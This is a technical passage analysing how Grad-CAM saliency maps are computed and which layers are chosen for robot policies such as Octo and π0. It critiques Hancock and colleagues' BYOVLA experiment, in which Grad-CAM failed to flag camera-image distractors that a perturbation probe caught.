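Octo represents the instruction as 16 tokens and each frame as 256 tokens from the main camera, plus 64 from a wrist camera if there is one. Ghosh and colleagues trained Octo on two frames at a time, the current one and the one before, so an input contains up to 640 image tokens. The instruction comes first in the sequence, followed by the frames in order of time, with learned readout tokens inserted for each time step.

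The attention mask lets image tokens attend to the instruction and to image tokens from the same or earlier frames. A readout token attends to the instruction and image tokens before it, but no instruction or image token attends to a readout token. An engineer can therefore add a new output without changing what the rest of the network computes.

Ghosh and colleagues do not describe instruction tokens attending to image tokens. The causal mask probably blocks this attention, since the instruction precedes the images. The block $A^{ti}$, in which words attend to patches, would then contain only zeros, and the usable instruction–image block would be $A^{it}$, in which patches attend to words.

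This reverses the flow of information in ALBEF, where patches supply content to words. In Octo, the product of weight and gradient estimates how much $y$ would fall if a patch stopped receiving a word's value vector. A bright patch is one where information from the instruction raised $y$. The patch's appearance matters indirectly, because it shapes the query that determines how much the patch attends to each word. But the product does not measure what the patch contributes to the action.

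A towel can affect the action without appearing on such a map. If its patches don't attend to the instruction, their weights in the block are zero and the map is dark there. The readout token can still attend to those patches directly and pass their information to the action head. With one frame from the main camera and one readout token, the block also contains only about 6% of the attention weights that the mask allows, while weights between patches make up 93%.

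The readout token's row of attention weights would correspond more closely to ALBEF's map, because ALBEF computes its matching score from a classification token, and Ghosh and colleagues compare the readout token to the one in the language model BERT. For the main camera, the row has 256 weights per head. Multiplying each weight by its gradient estimates what each patch's vector adds to the readout token in that layer, although the vector may already contain information from other patches.

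In the last layer, layer 12, only the readout token's row gives a map. The action head takes only readout tokens as input, so that layer's updates to the image tokens don't affect the actions, and the gradients of the instruction–image block are exactly zero.

The released code complicates this account. According to the model card, rail-berkeley's *Octo Base*, version 1.5 repeats the instruction tokens at every time step and fixes an off-by-one error in the attention mask. The developers released the update on 23 May 2024, and its notes, in HomerW's *Merge pull request #92 from octo-models/new_release* (2024), describe the repetition as a way to improve cross-attention between visual and language tokens.

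This purpose makes sense if the copies follow the rule for image tokens. They could then attend to the images in their own frame, and version 1.5 would have a block in which words attend to patches, as ALBEF does. The release notes don't specify the mask for the copies, so anyone computing a map should inspect the attention weights first. A block full of zeros would show that the mask prevents words from attending to patches.

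### Hancock and colleagues' formula

Hancock and colleagues used Grad-CAM on Octo-Base as a rival to their perturbation test, and the regions it selected left out distractors that affected the policy. They took the attention weights between instruction and image tokens from layer 6, halfway through the transformer, and discarded the entries for wrist and readout tokens. For each head, they averaged the weights over the instruction tokens and did the same with the gradients. With $M$ instruction tokens, this gives

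$$\bar{A}^h_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i A^h_{ij}\qquad\qquad \bar{G}^h_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ij}}$$

They then multiplied the two averages patch by patch and averaged over the $H$ heads:

$$L_j=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h\bar{G}^h_j\bar{A}^h_j$$

The 256 results form a 16-by-16 map, which they smoothed with a Gaussian blur. They selected the regions whose scores fell in the top quarter of the range between the lowest and highest scores.

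Hancock and colleagues call this the standard Grad-CAM calculation, but it differs from the original. It treats attention heads as channels and keeps a separate gradient for each patch, which makes it closer to HiResCAM and prevents gradients at different positions from cancelling out.

Cancellation returns through the average over words. For a single head and patch, the difference between averaging the products and multiplying the averages is exactly

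$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i G_iA_i-\bar{G}\bar{A}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\left(G_i-\bar{G}\right)\left(A_i-\bar{A}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between weights and gradients across words, which Hancock and colleagues' formula leaves out. The omission matters most when the few words with large weights also have unusual gradients, as "carrot" might when the task is to pick up a carrot.

The formula can even reverse the sign of a patch's score. In an invented example with two words, the weights are 0.4 and 0, and the gradients are +1 and −3. The second word contributes nothing to the head's output because its weight is zero, so averaging the products correctly counts only the first word and gives 0.2. Multiplying the averages gives 0.2 × −1 = −0.2, because the second word's gradient still enters the average.

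Padding could cause the same problem. Octo always uses 16 instruction tokens, but "place the carrot on yellow plate" has only six words, so several of the tokens are probably padding. Even if the mask gives padding a weight of zero, the gradients for those tokens can still enter $\bar{G}$ and shift the score of every patch.

The formula has no ReLU, so a patch can have a negative score. But keeping only the highest scores would still leave out a patch that strongly pushed $y$ down, just as a ReLU would. If the cutoff is a quarter of the way down from the highest score to the lowest, such a patch also lowers the cutoff and lets through more patches with weakly positive scores. This kind of relative cutoff always selects something, even when no region of the scene has much effect on the action.

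The largest omission in Hancock and colleagues' description is the target scalar, the number from which they started their one backward pass through the policy. If it was the sum of the action's components, the towel in the earlier example, which contributed (0.8, −0.6) mm, would count for 0.2 mm, although it shifts the gripper by 1 mm. The perturbation test would measure the full shift, so the two methods could disagree about the towel even if the gradients perfectly described the network's behaviour.

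The paper also does not state which release of Octo it used, or whether words or patches supplied the queries. An engineer reproducing the map would have to guess these details and how to treat the diffusion head's noise. The experiment's result therefore applies to one particular map, and another target scalar might have selected the towel.

### Grad-CAM on Octo's convolutional layers

A team led from Siemens addressed the target scalar directly. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025), in *Beyond performance*, modified Grad-CAM so that it works with any output, including continuous actions and internal vectors. Their version reduces the output $y$, which may have any number of entries, to a single number $f(y)$, such as its sum or mean. The weight of channel $k$ becomes

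$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial f(y)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The rest follows the original method.

Octo passes each image through a few convolutional layers before cutting it into tokens. Kube and colleagues used the output of the last of these layers, rather than attention weights, as the activations $A^k$ in this formula. They first ran the policy normally and stored this output. In a second pass, they skipped the convolutional layers, fed in the stored values directly, and computed the gradients with respect to these values. They used the readout tokens for $y$ and the sum of all entries for $f$. They left out the action head because they had no well-trained head for their simulated robot.

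| | Selvaraju and colleagues | Hancock and colleagues | Kube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target scalar | Class score | Not stated | Sum of readout values |
| Tensor | Last convolutional layer | Instruction–image attention in layer 6 | Last convolutional layer before the transformer |
| Gradients averaged over | Positions | Words | Positions |
| Negative scores | Set to zero | Kept | Set to zero |

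The gradient in Kube and colleagues' method passes through all 12 transformer layers, so it includes every route from the image to the readout tokens, not just the route through one block of attention weights. But the method also has the original Grad-CAM's weakness of averaging gradients over positions.

This weakness is more serious before the transformer than at the end of a classifier. The early layers respond to local patterns, and each channel has the same weight across the image. Two towels that look alike at this stage are equally bright on the map, even if the readout tokens depend on only one of them. The instruction can change the map only by changing the channel weights. "Grab the purple eggplant" could brighten the eggplant by giving more weight to channels that respond to its colour, but this would also brighten any other object that activates those channels.

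The sum of the readout values is also hard to interpret because it weights every entry of this 768-dimensional vector equally, while the action head may depend strongly on some directions in the vector and hardly at all on others. Kube and colleagues say in a footnote that equal weighting worked best for showing the model's general focus. That is a reason to prefer the resulting pictures, but it doesn't show that the sum matters for the actions.

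The sum may be even stranger if Octo's transformer ends with layer normalisation, as standard vision transformers do. This operation subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Before the scale and offset, the entries always add up to zero, so the final sum would respond to the image only because the learned scales differ between entries.

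### Octo in simulation

Kube and colleagues wanted to know why Octo failed at simple table-top tasks in simulation. A robot arm had to touch or approach an object that the instruction identified by colour or shape. Neither Octo-Base nor the smaller Octo-Small solved any of the tasks without further training.

The team then froze Octo and used reinforcement learning to train new action heads on its readout tokens. They tried about 50 set-ups, but none of the resulting heads solved even the simplified tasks. The best run reached a success rate of about 25% during training, mostly because of lucky object positions and behaviour that ignored the images. When the heads received the distances to the target from the simulator instead, the best ones succeeded every time after 80,000 training steps. The training method therefore worked, and the problem was what the readout tokens provided.

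To look for the cause, the team drew heatmaps for simulated images and for two recordings from Bridge, a dataset of real robot demonstrations included in Octo's training data. One recording showed a tidy scene and the other a cluttered one.

| Images | Octo-Base | Octo-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Real, tidy | Bright mostly on relevant objects; changes with the instruction | Less accurate than Octo-Base; still changes with the instruction |
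| Real, cluttered | Fails to separate the objects well; changes little with the instruction | Usually follows the instruction, but with stray bright areas |
| Simulated | Bright mostly on irrelevant or random areas | Bright on the objects and gripper; does not change with the instruction |

They also drew maps with every channel weight set to one, which show where the convolutional layers respond before the transformer has any influence. In simulation, these maps missed the relevant objects almost entirely for Octo-Base but covered them well for Octo-Small. Kube and colleagues concluded that Octo-Base's convolutional layers had overfitted to the training images, whereas Octo-Small had trouble connecting the instruction with unfamiliar images. The two models failed the same tasks, so the researchers could not have inferred different causes from success rates alone.

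The diagnosis is plausible, but it relies on the maps being faithful, which Kube and colleagues checked in two ways. When they replaced the transformer's weights with random ones, most maps went blank and some turned to noise, which suggests that the maps depend on what the transformer has learned. When they changed the instruction for a tidy scene, the bright area moved from the space beside a pot to an eggplant.

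Neither check alters a region of the image, so neither is a perturbation test. The randomisation check may also be weaker than it looks. If the transformer ends in layer normalisation and the randomisation reset all the normalisation scales to the same value, the readout values would sum to a constant. The gradients of that sum would then be zero, and the maps would go blank for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

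Kube and colleagues otherwise judged the maps by whether they covered the task-relevant objects, which tests their plausibility. When a map looked wrong, they suggested that the model might be at fault, and they compared several maps to identify outliers. This makes it hard to tell a bad map from a bad policy. For Octo-Small in simulation, if the map doesn't change with the instruction, the readout tokens may not change either, or they may change in ways that the sum and the channel averages hide. Comparing the readout vectors for two instructions would help tell which is true, and blurring one object at a time would show which parts of the image the vectors depend on.

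## Why intermediate layers are chosen, and what layer comparisons show

Each of Octo's 12 transformer layers gives its own Grad-CAM map for the same image and instruction. Hancock and colleagues used the map from layer 6. The only reason they give is that work in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, suggests that intermediate layers contain salient features. Yet they also criticise gradient-based maps as brittle and cite the choice of layer as a detail that can change the result.

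Comparisons on other models favour layers away from both ends of the network, but not the midpoint in particular. Most of them measure how well a layer's map locates an object that a person has named. An engineer looking for distractors instead needs the layer whose map best predicts what changes the policy's actions.

### The argument for layer 6

Hancock and colleagues cite four works, three of them about language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on token vectors from the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Many of the directions matched recognisable concepts, and some responded both to text about a thing and to pictures of it. Researchers call such directions features. The middle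 of that model therefore contains salient features, but the study covered only one layer, so it doesn't show how that layer compares with the others.

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied the same technique to GPT-4, at a layer about five sixths of the way through. In a 12-layer network, that would be layer 10 rather than the middle layer, 6.

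*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) changed the activation function in the feed-forward networks of language models so that more individual neurons responded to something a person could name. Neurons in the middle layers tended to respond to more abstract patterns than neurons near the input or output. This supports the general claim about intermediate layers, but the evidence comes from feed-forward networks, not attention.

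The fourth work, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), is an earlier paper by Chefer, Gur and Wolf on image and text classifiers. Their method follows relevance through all the layers, so it offers no reason to pick one. They used the last attention layer for their Grad-CAM baseline, and Wall and colleagues quote them calling this "the best way we found to apply GradCAM". The paper is the only one of the four that applied Grad-CAM to a transformer, and it used a different layer from the one it is cited to support.

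Even if the middle layers of every transformer held the richest features, layer 6 might not give the best map. A feature is a direction in a token's vector, while Hancock and colleagues built their map from attention weights between the instruction and the image. The vectors at layer 6 could contain detailed information about the carrot even if the attention between instruction and image in that layer moved almost none of it.

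A feature can also be present without affecting the output. An experimenter might recover the towel's colour from a token's vector even though no later layer uses the direction that encodes it. A feature can also affect the output without appearing in the map, since a map from layer 6 omits whatever the towel contributes through other layers.

It is also uncertain whether layers at the same relative depth serve the same function in language models and robot policies. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 predict text, whereas Octo learned to predict movements from robot demonstrations. A direct test would change the instruction–image attention in one layer at a time and record the effect on the actions, as researchers do when they block attention in selected layers.

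### What changes with depth

A better argument for middle layers is based on how tokens change as they pass through the network. At the first layer, a patch token represents little more than its own small area of the image. Patches from a carrot and an orange may have almost the same vector, so attention between them and the word "carrot" can reflect colour and texture but little of the object's overall shape. Each later layer adds context from other patches and from the instruction.

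By the last layers, each token has accumulated so much context that it may contain little information about its own position. A map from a late layer can therefore be bright on the plate when the information came from the towel.

Gradients also disappear towards the output. Wall and colleagues drew maps for every layer of ViT-B/16, the image classifier from their terrier example. In the last layer, the maps that weight features by the average gradient of the patch tokens were nearly blank, because the classifier's output depends only on the classification token. The instruction–image block in Octo's layer 12 has zero gradients for the same reason. The decline starts before the last layer because the readout token has fewer layers left to pick up what a patch received from the instruction, with six remaining after layer 6 and only one after layer 11.

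*Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) describes Grad-CAM as a partial linearisation of the model downstream of the chosen layer. A later layer leaves less of the network to approximate, so its gradients may predict the effect of a change in its activations more accurately. But tokens in later layers are less closely tied to places in the image, so an intermediate layer is a compromise.

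This reasoning rules out the extremes, but it isn't enough to choose between layers 4, 6 and 8. The best compromise depends on how quickly a network mixes its tokens and how nonlinear its later layers are.

A policy closer to current designs shows similar changes with depth. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They recorded where human operators looked while controlling a robot, and trained the policy on images with a crosshair at that point. To see whether the policy connected its instruction to the scene, they examined the attention from instruction tokens to the 256 patches of the head camera's image. Attention in the early layers of the 18-layer backbone was close to uniform. From layer 14 onwards it was sharp but had little to do with the image's content. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged the maps over layers 8 to 13, where they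 found the instruction affected them most.

They attribute the late maps to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever the input contains. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so when no token is useful to a head, its attention often goes to a token whose value vector adds little. A vision transformer can also use a background patch to store information about the whole image. Attention to that patch may then matter for the output, but the patch's position doesn't show where the information came from.

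Zhou and colleagues used raw attention without gradients, so their reasons for avoiding the two ends of the network carry over to Grad-CAM only in part. Suppose a word in a late layer puts most of its attention on a background patch that acts as a sink:

| Patch | Weight | Gradient | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Carrot | 0.06 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Towel | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |

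Raw attention would show one bright spot on the background, while the Grad-CAM map would show the towel and the carrot. Grad-CAM suppresses the sink only if the sink's value vector has almost no effect on the target scalar. With a gradient of 0.5 instead of 0.01, the background patch would score 0.45 and dominate the Grad-CAM map too.

Uniform attention is also less of a problem for Grad-CAM. If a word gives each of 256 patches a weight of 1/256, the raw map is blank, but the gradients can still differ from patch to patch, and multiplying them all by the same weight preserves their pattern. The head then passes on an average over the whole image, and the map marks the patches that moved this average in a direction that raises the target scalar. Zhou and colleagues did not compute Grad-CAM maps for the early or late layers of π0, so whether those maps would be useful is an open question.

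### Which layer best locates a named object

The most detailed comparisons of Grad-CAM layers come from models that match captions to images. These comparisons measure grounding, which means finding the part of an image that a phrase describes. In the ALBEF study, Li and colleagues measured grounding accuracy on the RefCOCO+ validation set for each of the six cross-attention layers. They found the third layer most accurate and called it "specialized in grounding".

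Li and colleagues also compared the third layer with a map from the last layer of the image encoder. The result is easy to mistake for a comparison between a middle layer and a final one:

| Images | Third cross-attention layer | Last layer of the image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 58.46% | 51.58% |
| Test set A | 65.89% | 60.09% |
| Test set B | 46.25% | 40.19% |

The two maps also have different target scalars, and only the first uses attention between text and image. The gap of six or seven points could come from any of these differences. Only the comparison of accuracies across the six cross-attention layers isolates the effect of the layer.

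The third layer's validation figure may also be slightly too high, because Li and colleagues compared the layers on the same validation set. The gap is almost as large on the two test sets, so selecting the layer this way can't explain much of it. Test set B is more relevant to a kitchen robot because it contains objects other than people. The map led to the right box for fewer than half of the phrases in that set.

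Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in another model of the same kind, BLIP, which can both write captions and score how well a caption matches an image. Each function has its own 12 cross-attention layers. *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* compares raw attention with Grad-CAM at every layer for both functions, which makes 48 combinations. On RefCOCO+, Grad-CAM for the matching score at layer 7 located objects much more accurately than any other combination.

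They then tested the 12 heads of layer 7 separately. Heads 1, 6 and 11 did much better than the rest, but the average over all 12 heads was about as accurate as the best single head. This supports the usual practice of averaging over heads, at least for grounding. The heads in a robot policy might behave differently, but the comparison would be easy to repeat there.

Wall and colleagues drew a separate map for each word at each cross-attention layer of another version of BLIP. The maps from intermediate layers were more concentrated on specific regions, while those from later layers tended to be diffuse, or blank for words other than the classification token. In their ViT-B/16 example, the intermediate layers also often looked more convincing than the last one. Wall and colleagues present these pictures as illustrations, not a benchmark, so the pictures add some support to the pattern but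 don't show how often it holds.

The middle layers of ALBEF and BLIP differ from those of Octo, although the choice of the third layer of six in ALBEF and the seventh of 12 in BLIP suggests a rule about relative depth. ALBEF finishes encoding the image before its first cross-attention layer, so all six cross-attention layers read the same image tokens. BLIP also takes its keys and values from the output of its image encoder.

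The image tokens don't change between ALBEF's third and sixth layers, so a loss of locality can't explain why the third does better than the sixth. The difference must come from the text tokens, which do change, or from the gradients. In the sixth layer, only the classification token still has a gradient, so a map averaged over all the words depends on that token alone.

In Octo, the patches change in every layer, which makes it more like ViT-B/16 and π0 than ALBEF or BLIP. The measured accuracies therefore come from the models least like Octo in this way, and the only evidence from the more similar networks is example pictures and a description of raw attention.

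Choosing a layer by grounding accuracy also favors plausible maps over faithful ones, which can hide the errors that an engineer looking for distractors hopes to find. Suppose the instruction is to put the carrot on the plate. One layer's map is bright only on the carrot and the plate, while another's is also bright on a towel. If blurring the towel shifts the gripper by 4 mm, the second map is more faithful, but the first would score higher on a grounding test because the instruction doesn't mention a towel.

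The comparison with human attention has the same limitation. Li and colleagues used the third layer for that test too, on 1,374 pairs of questions and images. They call the rank correlation of 0.205 high and conclude that ALBEF attends to appropriate regions when making decisions. But at that correlation, people's ranking of regions accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the model's ranking.

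### Which layer best predicts the output

Hou and Castanon compared layers with a perturbation test on text rather than images. They used two versions of RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted news articles into four topics. They applied Grad-CAM to each layer's output token vectors, using the predicted class's score as the target scalar.

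The test has two parts. In the revealing game, all words start out masked and the experimenter uncovers them in order of their score, so a good map makes accuracy rise quickly. In the hiding game, the experimenter masks words step by step and a good map makes accuracy fall quickly. The paper says that the least important words go first in the hiding game, but its scoring makes sense only if the most important ones do. Each result is the area under the accuracy curve:

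| Source of the scores | Reviews: revealing (higher is better) | Reviews: hiding (lower is better) | News: revealing (higher is better) | News: hiding (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Layer 5 | 0.832 | 0.640 | – | – |
| Layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Layer 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 | – | – |
| Layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
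| Layer 9 | – | – | 0.879 | 0.774 |
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

A dash marks a layer that was not among the best for that task. Intermediate layers do better than the input embeddings in both games. This is the strongest evidence here that they can give more faithful maps, not just more plausible ones. But the best layer for reviews, layer 7, is not among the top three for news, where layer 6 is best. The two classifiers have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained model, so the best layer depends on the task as well as the design. In a robot policy, the best layer for picking up a carrot may therefore differ from the best layer for opening a drawer.

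Hou and Castanon explain the advantage of intermediate layers differently from Hancock and colleagues. They cite a survey of research on BERT, a closely related language model, which found that early layers hold information about word order, middle layers about syntax, and final layers about the task. Grad-CAM at layer 7 reflects only the processing after that layer. On their account, the map improves because it leaves out the earlier layers' processing of word order and grammar, and the useful information lies in the layers after the chosen one.

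Hou and Castanon also had to correct for a loss of locality, because after several layers the vector at a given position no longer represents only the word at that position. They used RoBERTa's pretrained output layer, which predicts words from vectors, to estimate which of the input words each vector represented, and then redistributed the scores among those words. Octo has no pretrained layer that could convert a token in the middle of the network back into image patches, so the same correction is not available. Without it, the advantage of intermediate layers might be smaller in Octo.

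Even at its best layer, Grad-CAM did not match the best perturbation method on news articles. Shapley values, which estimate a word's importance from its effect in many combinations with other words, scored 0.567 in the hiding game, compared with 0.739 for Grad-CAM at layer 6. The scores in the revealing game were much closer, at 0.905 for Shapley values and 0.895 for Grad-CAM. A well-chosen layer can therefore identify enough words for a correct classification but miss others that the classifier could use instead. The hiding game is more relevant to distractors, because the engineer wants to find every region that affects the action.

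Hou and Castanon's test is limited because they chose the best layers using the same games that supply the scores, which slightly favours those layers over the fixed alternatives. They also used token vectors, whereas Hancock and colleagues used attention weights. Bousselham and colleagues' removal tests on images don't establish a best depth either, because the layer and formula changed together.

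### Rules for choosing a layer

| Rule | Example | What it selects for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed midpoint | Hancock and colleagues: layer 6 of 12 | Nothing measured on the policy | The best layer can vary with model and task |
| Grounding accuracy | ALBEF: layer 3 of 6; BLIP: layer 7 of 12 | Maps that find the named object | Penalises maps that reveal a distractor |
| Band of layers | Zhou and colleagues: layers 8 to 13 of 18 | Maps that change with the instruction | Gives no evidence about the actions |
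| All layers | Chefer and colleagues; LeGrad | Coverage of the whole network | A few layers can dominate the result |
| Perturbation score | Hou and Castanon: layer 7 for reviews, layer 6 for news | Maps that predict changes in the output | Needs extra runs and separate test scenes |

Always using the midpoint layer prevents anyone from adjusting the choice after seeing the maps, and it is a reasonable default for a first look at a policy. But if a map from the midpoint performs badly, we can't tell whether the problem is Grad-CAM or an unlucky choice of layer.

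Combining a band of layers makes the result less dependent on any one layer. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines gradient-weighted attention from layers 8 to 15 of the language model in a navigation policy. Raw attention is simple to average over a band because its weights have the same scale in every layer, but the scale of the products of weights and gradients varies between layers. Suppose the carrot and the towel score 0.02 and 0.01 in one layer, and 0.1 and 0.5 in another. The average is 0.06 for the carrot and 0.255 for the towel, so the second layer almost entirely determines the map.

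Rescaling each layer's map to the range from 0 to 1 would remove this imbalance, but it would also give a layer that hardly affects the action the same weight as the most influential one. The unscaled sum of the signed products is easier to interpret. It estimates, to first order, how much the target scalar would fall if the patch's contributions through this attention were removed from all the layers in the band at once. The estimate becomes less reliable as the band grows, because removing more contributions takes the network further from the state in which the gradients were computed.

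Zhou and colleagues took a useful precaution with their band. They fixed it using the ordinary version of π0 and then applied it unchanged to the versions trained with gaze data, so they could not tune it to make their own method look better. They used it to compare maps for two instructions, one to stack the red bowls and the other to stack the yellow ones, with the scene unchanged. The table gives the difference between the two maps as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical, along with the success rate for each instruction:

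| Version of π0 | Difference between maps | Success, red bowls | Success, yellow bowls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.047 | 40% | 36% |
| Gaze used only in a training penalty on attention | 0.068 | 60% | 60% |
| Gaze shown as a crosshair | 0.117 | 84% | 60% |

The ordinary policy had the smallest difference and the lowest success rate, which is consistent with the band showing something relevant to behaviour. But the two versions trained with gaze data stacked the yellow bowls equally often, although their maps changed by very different amounts. Three policies are too few to establish a relationship, and a map can change with the instruction without showing which regions determine the action. The crosshair in the third version is also a visible mark that can attract attention.

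Combining all layers avoids having to choose a band of intermediate layers, but it includes the layers near the input and output that such a band leaves out. Simple averaging across layers hardly improved Grad-CAM in Bousselham and colleagues' tests. Chefer and colleagues' method did better in those tests, but its advantage would need to be tested on a robot policy.

For finding distractors, a perturbation score is the most suitable rule because it measures the property the engineer needs. In each of several calibration scenes, the engineer blurs one object at a time and records how far the action changes. The best layer is the one whose scores put the objects in the most similar order:

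$$l^*=\arg\max_l\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\rho\left(r_s^{(l)},\Delta_s\right)$$

Here $S$ is the number of scenes, $r_s^{(l)}$ lists the object scores for scene $s$ on the map from layer $l$, $\Delta_s$ lists the measured changes in the action, and $\rho$ is rank correlation.

To use this formula, the engineer must turn the patch map into one score per object. Adding up the patch values favours large objects, while averaging them ignores size. Li, Wang and colleagues compromised for BLIP by dividing the sum by the square root of the object's area, so on a uniform map an object four times as large as another would score twice as high. Blurring a large object also changes more pixels, so the engineer should try more than one of these options before attributing a poor correlation to the layer.

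Comparing layers takes little computation, because a single backward pass through Octo can provide the attention gradients for all 12. With 20 scenes, six objects in each and five sampled actions per image, the perturbations require at most 700 predictions. Hancock and colleagues report that Octo makes 13 predictions a second on their graphics card, so these runs would take less than a minute. Setting up the scenes and outlining the objects would take much longer.

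The main risk is choosing a layer that did well by chance. With one scene and six objects, the best rank correlation among 12 unrelated maps of random scores would average about 0.7. With 20 scenes, the highest of the 12 maps' average correlations would still be about 0.16. The engineer should therefore choose the layer on one set of scenes and report its correlation on another, ideally with different tasks.

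If every layer scores close to zero on the new scenes, choosing a different layer won't fix the map. The engineer would then have to change the target scalar or use the readout token's attention to the patches instead of the instruction–image block.

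## The robot experiment in which Grad-CAM missed distractors

Hancock and colleagues used Grad-CAM to choose which distractors to remove from a robot's camera image. The policy, Octo, had to put a carrot on a yellow plate while five irrelevant objects were in view, and software painted over some of them before the image reached Octo. The robot succeeded about as often as it did without distractors when a perturbation test chose which objects to paint over, but not when a Grad-CAM map chose them.

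The team concluded that the map missed regions that Octo's actions depended on. This is probably right for the scene they tested, but the success rates alone don't prove it. The experiment also covered only one of many possible Grad-CAM maps.

### How BYOVLA edits the image

The team's method, BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own Vision-Language-Action model"), changes the images a policy receives and leaves the policy itself alone. It works in four steps:

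1. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives the first camera image, the instruction and five worked examples. It lists the objects and background areas that are irrelevant to the task.
2. A segmentation model, Grounded-SAM2, finds the pixels that belong to each item on the list.
3. A sensitivity probe alters one of these regions at a time and measures how much the policy's actions change.
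4. If the change reaches a threshold, the software edits the region. It replaces an object with plausible background, which is known as inpainting. It gives a background area a random neutral colour, and tries new colours until the probe's reading falls below the threshold.

BYOVLA therefore edits a region only if it is irrelevant to the task and Octo is sensitive to it. The first condition protects objects like the carrot, which Octo should be sensitive to. The second limits the number of edits, because inpainting is imperfect and every edit can leave artefacts, so BYOVLA tries to edit as little as possible.

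The GPT-4o query runs once per episode and takes less than three seconds. The remaining steps take about two seconds with Octo. In most trials the probe ran only on the first image. Repeating it at every step gave no further benefit, which Hancock and colleagues attribute to the simple task and static scene.

### The sensitivity probe

The probe blurs a region if it is an object and adds random noise to its colours if it is background. Blurring a tiled wall had too little effect on the actions to be useful. Because Octo's output is random, the probe samples $K=5$ action sequences from the original image and five from the altered one. The reading for region $r$ is

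$$D(r)=\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{s=0}^{T}\left\lVert p_{i,s}-\tilde{p}_{i,s}\right\rVert$$

Here $p_{i,s}$ is the displacement that Octo commands at step $s$ of sample $i$ for the original image, and $\tilde{p}_{i,s}$ is the displacement it commands after the probe has altered region $r$. Each term is the distance in millimetres between these two commanded movements. The method also has weights for rotation and the gripper, but Hancock and colleagues set these to zero because they found that, with the gripper starting above the carrot, rotation and grip commands made no significant difference to success.

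With Octo, $T$ is 3, so the inner sum has four terms but the formula divides by three. If blurring the towel shifts the four actions by 1, 2, 2 and 1 mm, the formula gives 2 mm, although the average shift is 1.5 mm. This doesn't change the order of the regions, but a threshold of 2 mm corresponds to an average shift of 1.5 mm per action.

Octo's randomness also raises the readings. Distances can't be negative, so the average of five distances between random samples is above zero even for a region with no effect. If the sampled displacements vary independently with a standard deviation of σ along each axis, the expected reading for an unaltered image is about 3σ, so a σ of 0.7 mm would be enough to exceed the 2 mm threshold. Starting each pair of samples from the same random noise would avoid the problem, but Hancock and colleagues don't mention doing so. In the one trial they illustrate,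 two of the five objects stayed below the threshold, so randomness can't have pushed every object over it.

To set the threshold for objects, they first blurred irrelevant objects in images from 60 environments in Bridge, a dataset of robot demonstrations, and took the third quartile of the readings, about 5 mm. A manuscript on Hancock's website gives 50 environments and 4 mm instead. Because physical scale differs between environments, they then ran a few trials in their own kitchen and lowered the threshold to 2 mm. The same procedure gave a threshold of 1 mm for backgrounds.

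The probe doesn't seem to depend on a particular blur strength. In another test with 30 trials per method, the team varied the strength at random between samples, and BYOVLA still restored Octo's normal success rate.

### The Grad-CAM baseline

For the baseline, Hancock and colleagues replaced the probe with a Grad-CAM map and kept GPT-4o's list of irrelevant regions. They edited the irrelevant regions picked out by pixels in the top quarter of the layer-6 map's score range. They don't specify how much of an object those pixels had to cover.

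A second baseline had no selection step and edited everything on GPT-4o's list. It shows whether choosing between irrelevant regions is worth the trouble.

The probe had an advantage over Grad-CAM because the team adjusted the probe's threshold using robot trials in the test kitchen, but describes no such adjustment for the top-quarter rule. A different cutoff might have selected more distractors, and the team could have tried several on saved images without more robot trials.

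### Results with Octo

The object trials used an orange, a blue towel, a knife, a green cup and a donut. All five are types of object that appear in Bridge, which makes up a large part of Octo's training data. The team chose distractors that looked realistic but weakened the policy, so the size of the drop is not an estimate of what ordinary clutter does. Each method had 30 trials:

| Scene | What the software painted over | Success |
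|---|---|---|
| No distractors | Nothing | 67% |
| Five distractors | Nothing | 40% lower |
| Five distractors | Irrelevant objects that the probe flagged | Back to about 67% |
| Five distractors | Irrelevant objects that Grad-CAM marked | Short of 67% |
| Five distractors | Every object on GPT-4o's list | Short of 67% |

The 40% drop probably means 40 percentage points, from 67% to about 27%. Hancock and colleagues report that BYOVLA improved success by 20 to 40% across their experiments, and a recovery from 27% to 67% would account for the upper figure. The project page qualifies the recovery slightly, saying that Octo "(nearly)" regained its normal success rate.

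Failures looked much the same under every method. The arm closed its gripper too early or missed the carrot as it approached. The carrot's starting position varied by only 1 to 3 cm, less than the width of the open gripper. The distractors still caused failures, even though the task left some room for error.

In a separate test, the team removed the objects and changed the kitchen's tiles to yellow. Grad-CAM did slightly better than Octo alone, while BYOVLA raised success by about 25%. Each method had only 15 trials, so one success changes the success rate by almost 7 percentage points, and a slight lead could easily be luck. BYOVLA also uses the probe to decide when a new tile colour is acceptable, and Hancock and colleagues don't say whether the Grad-CAM baseline did the same.

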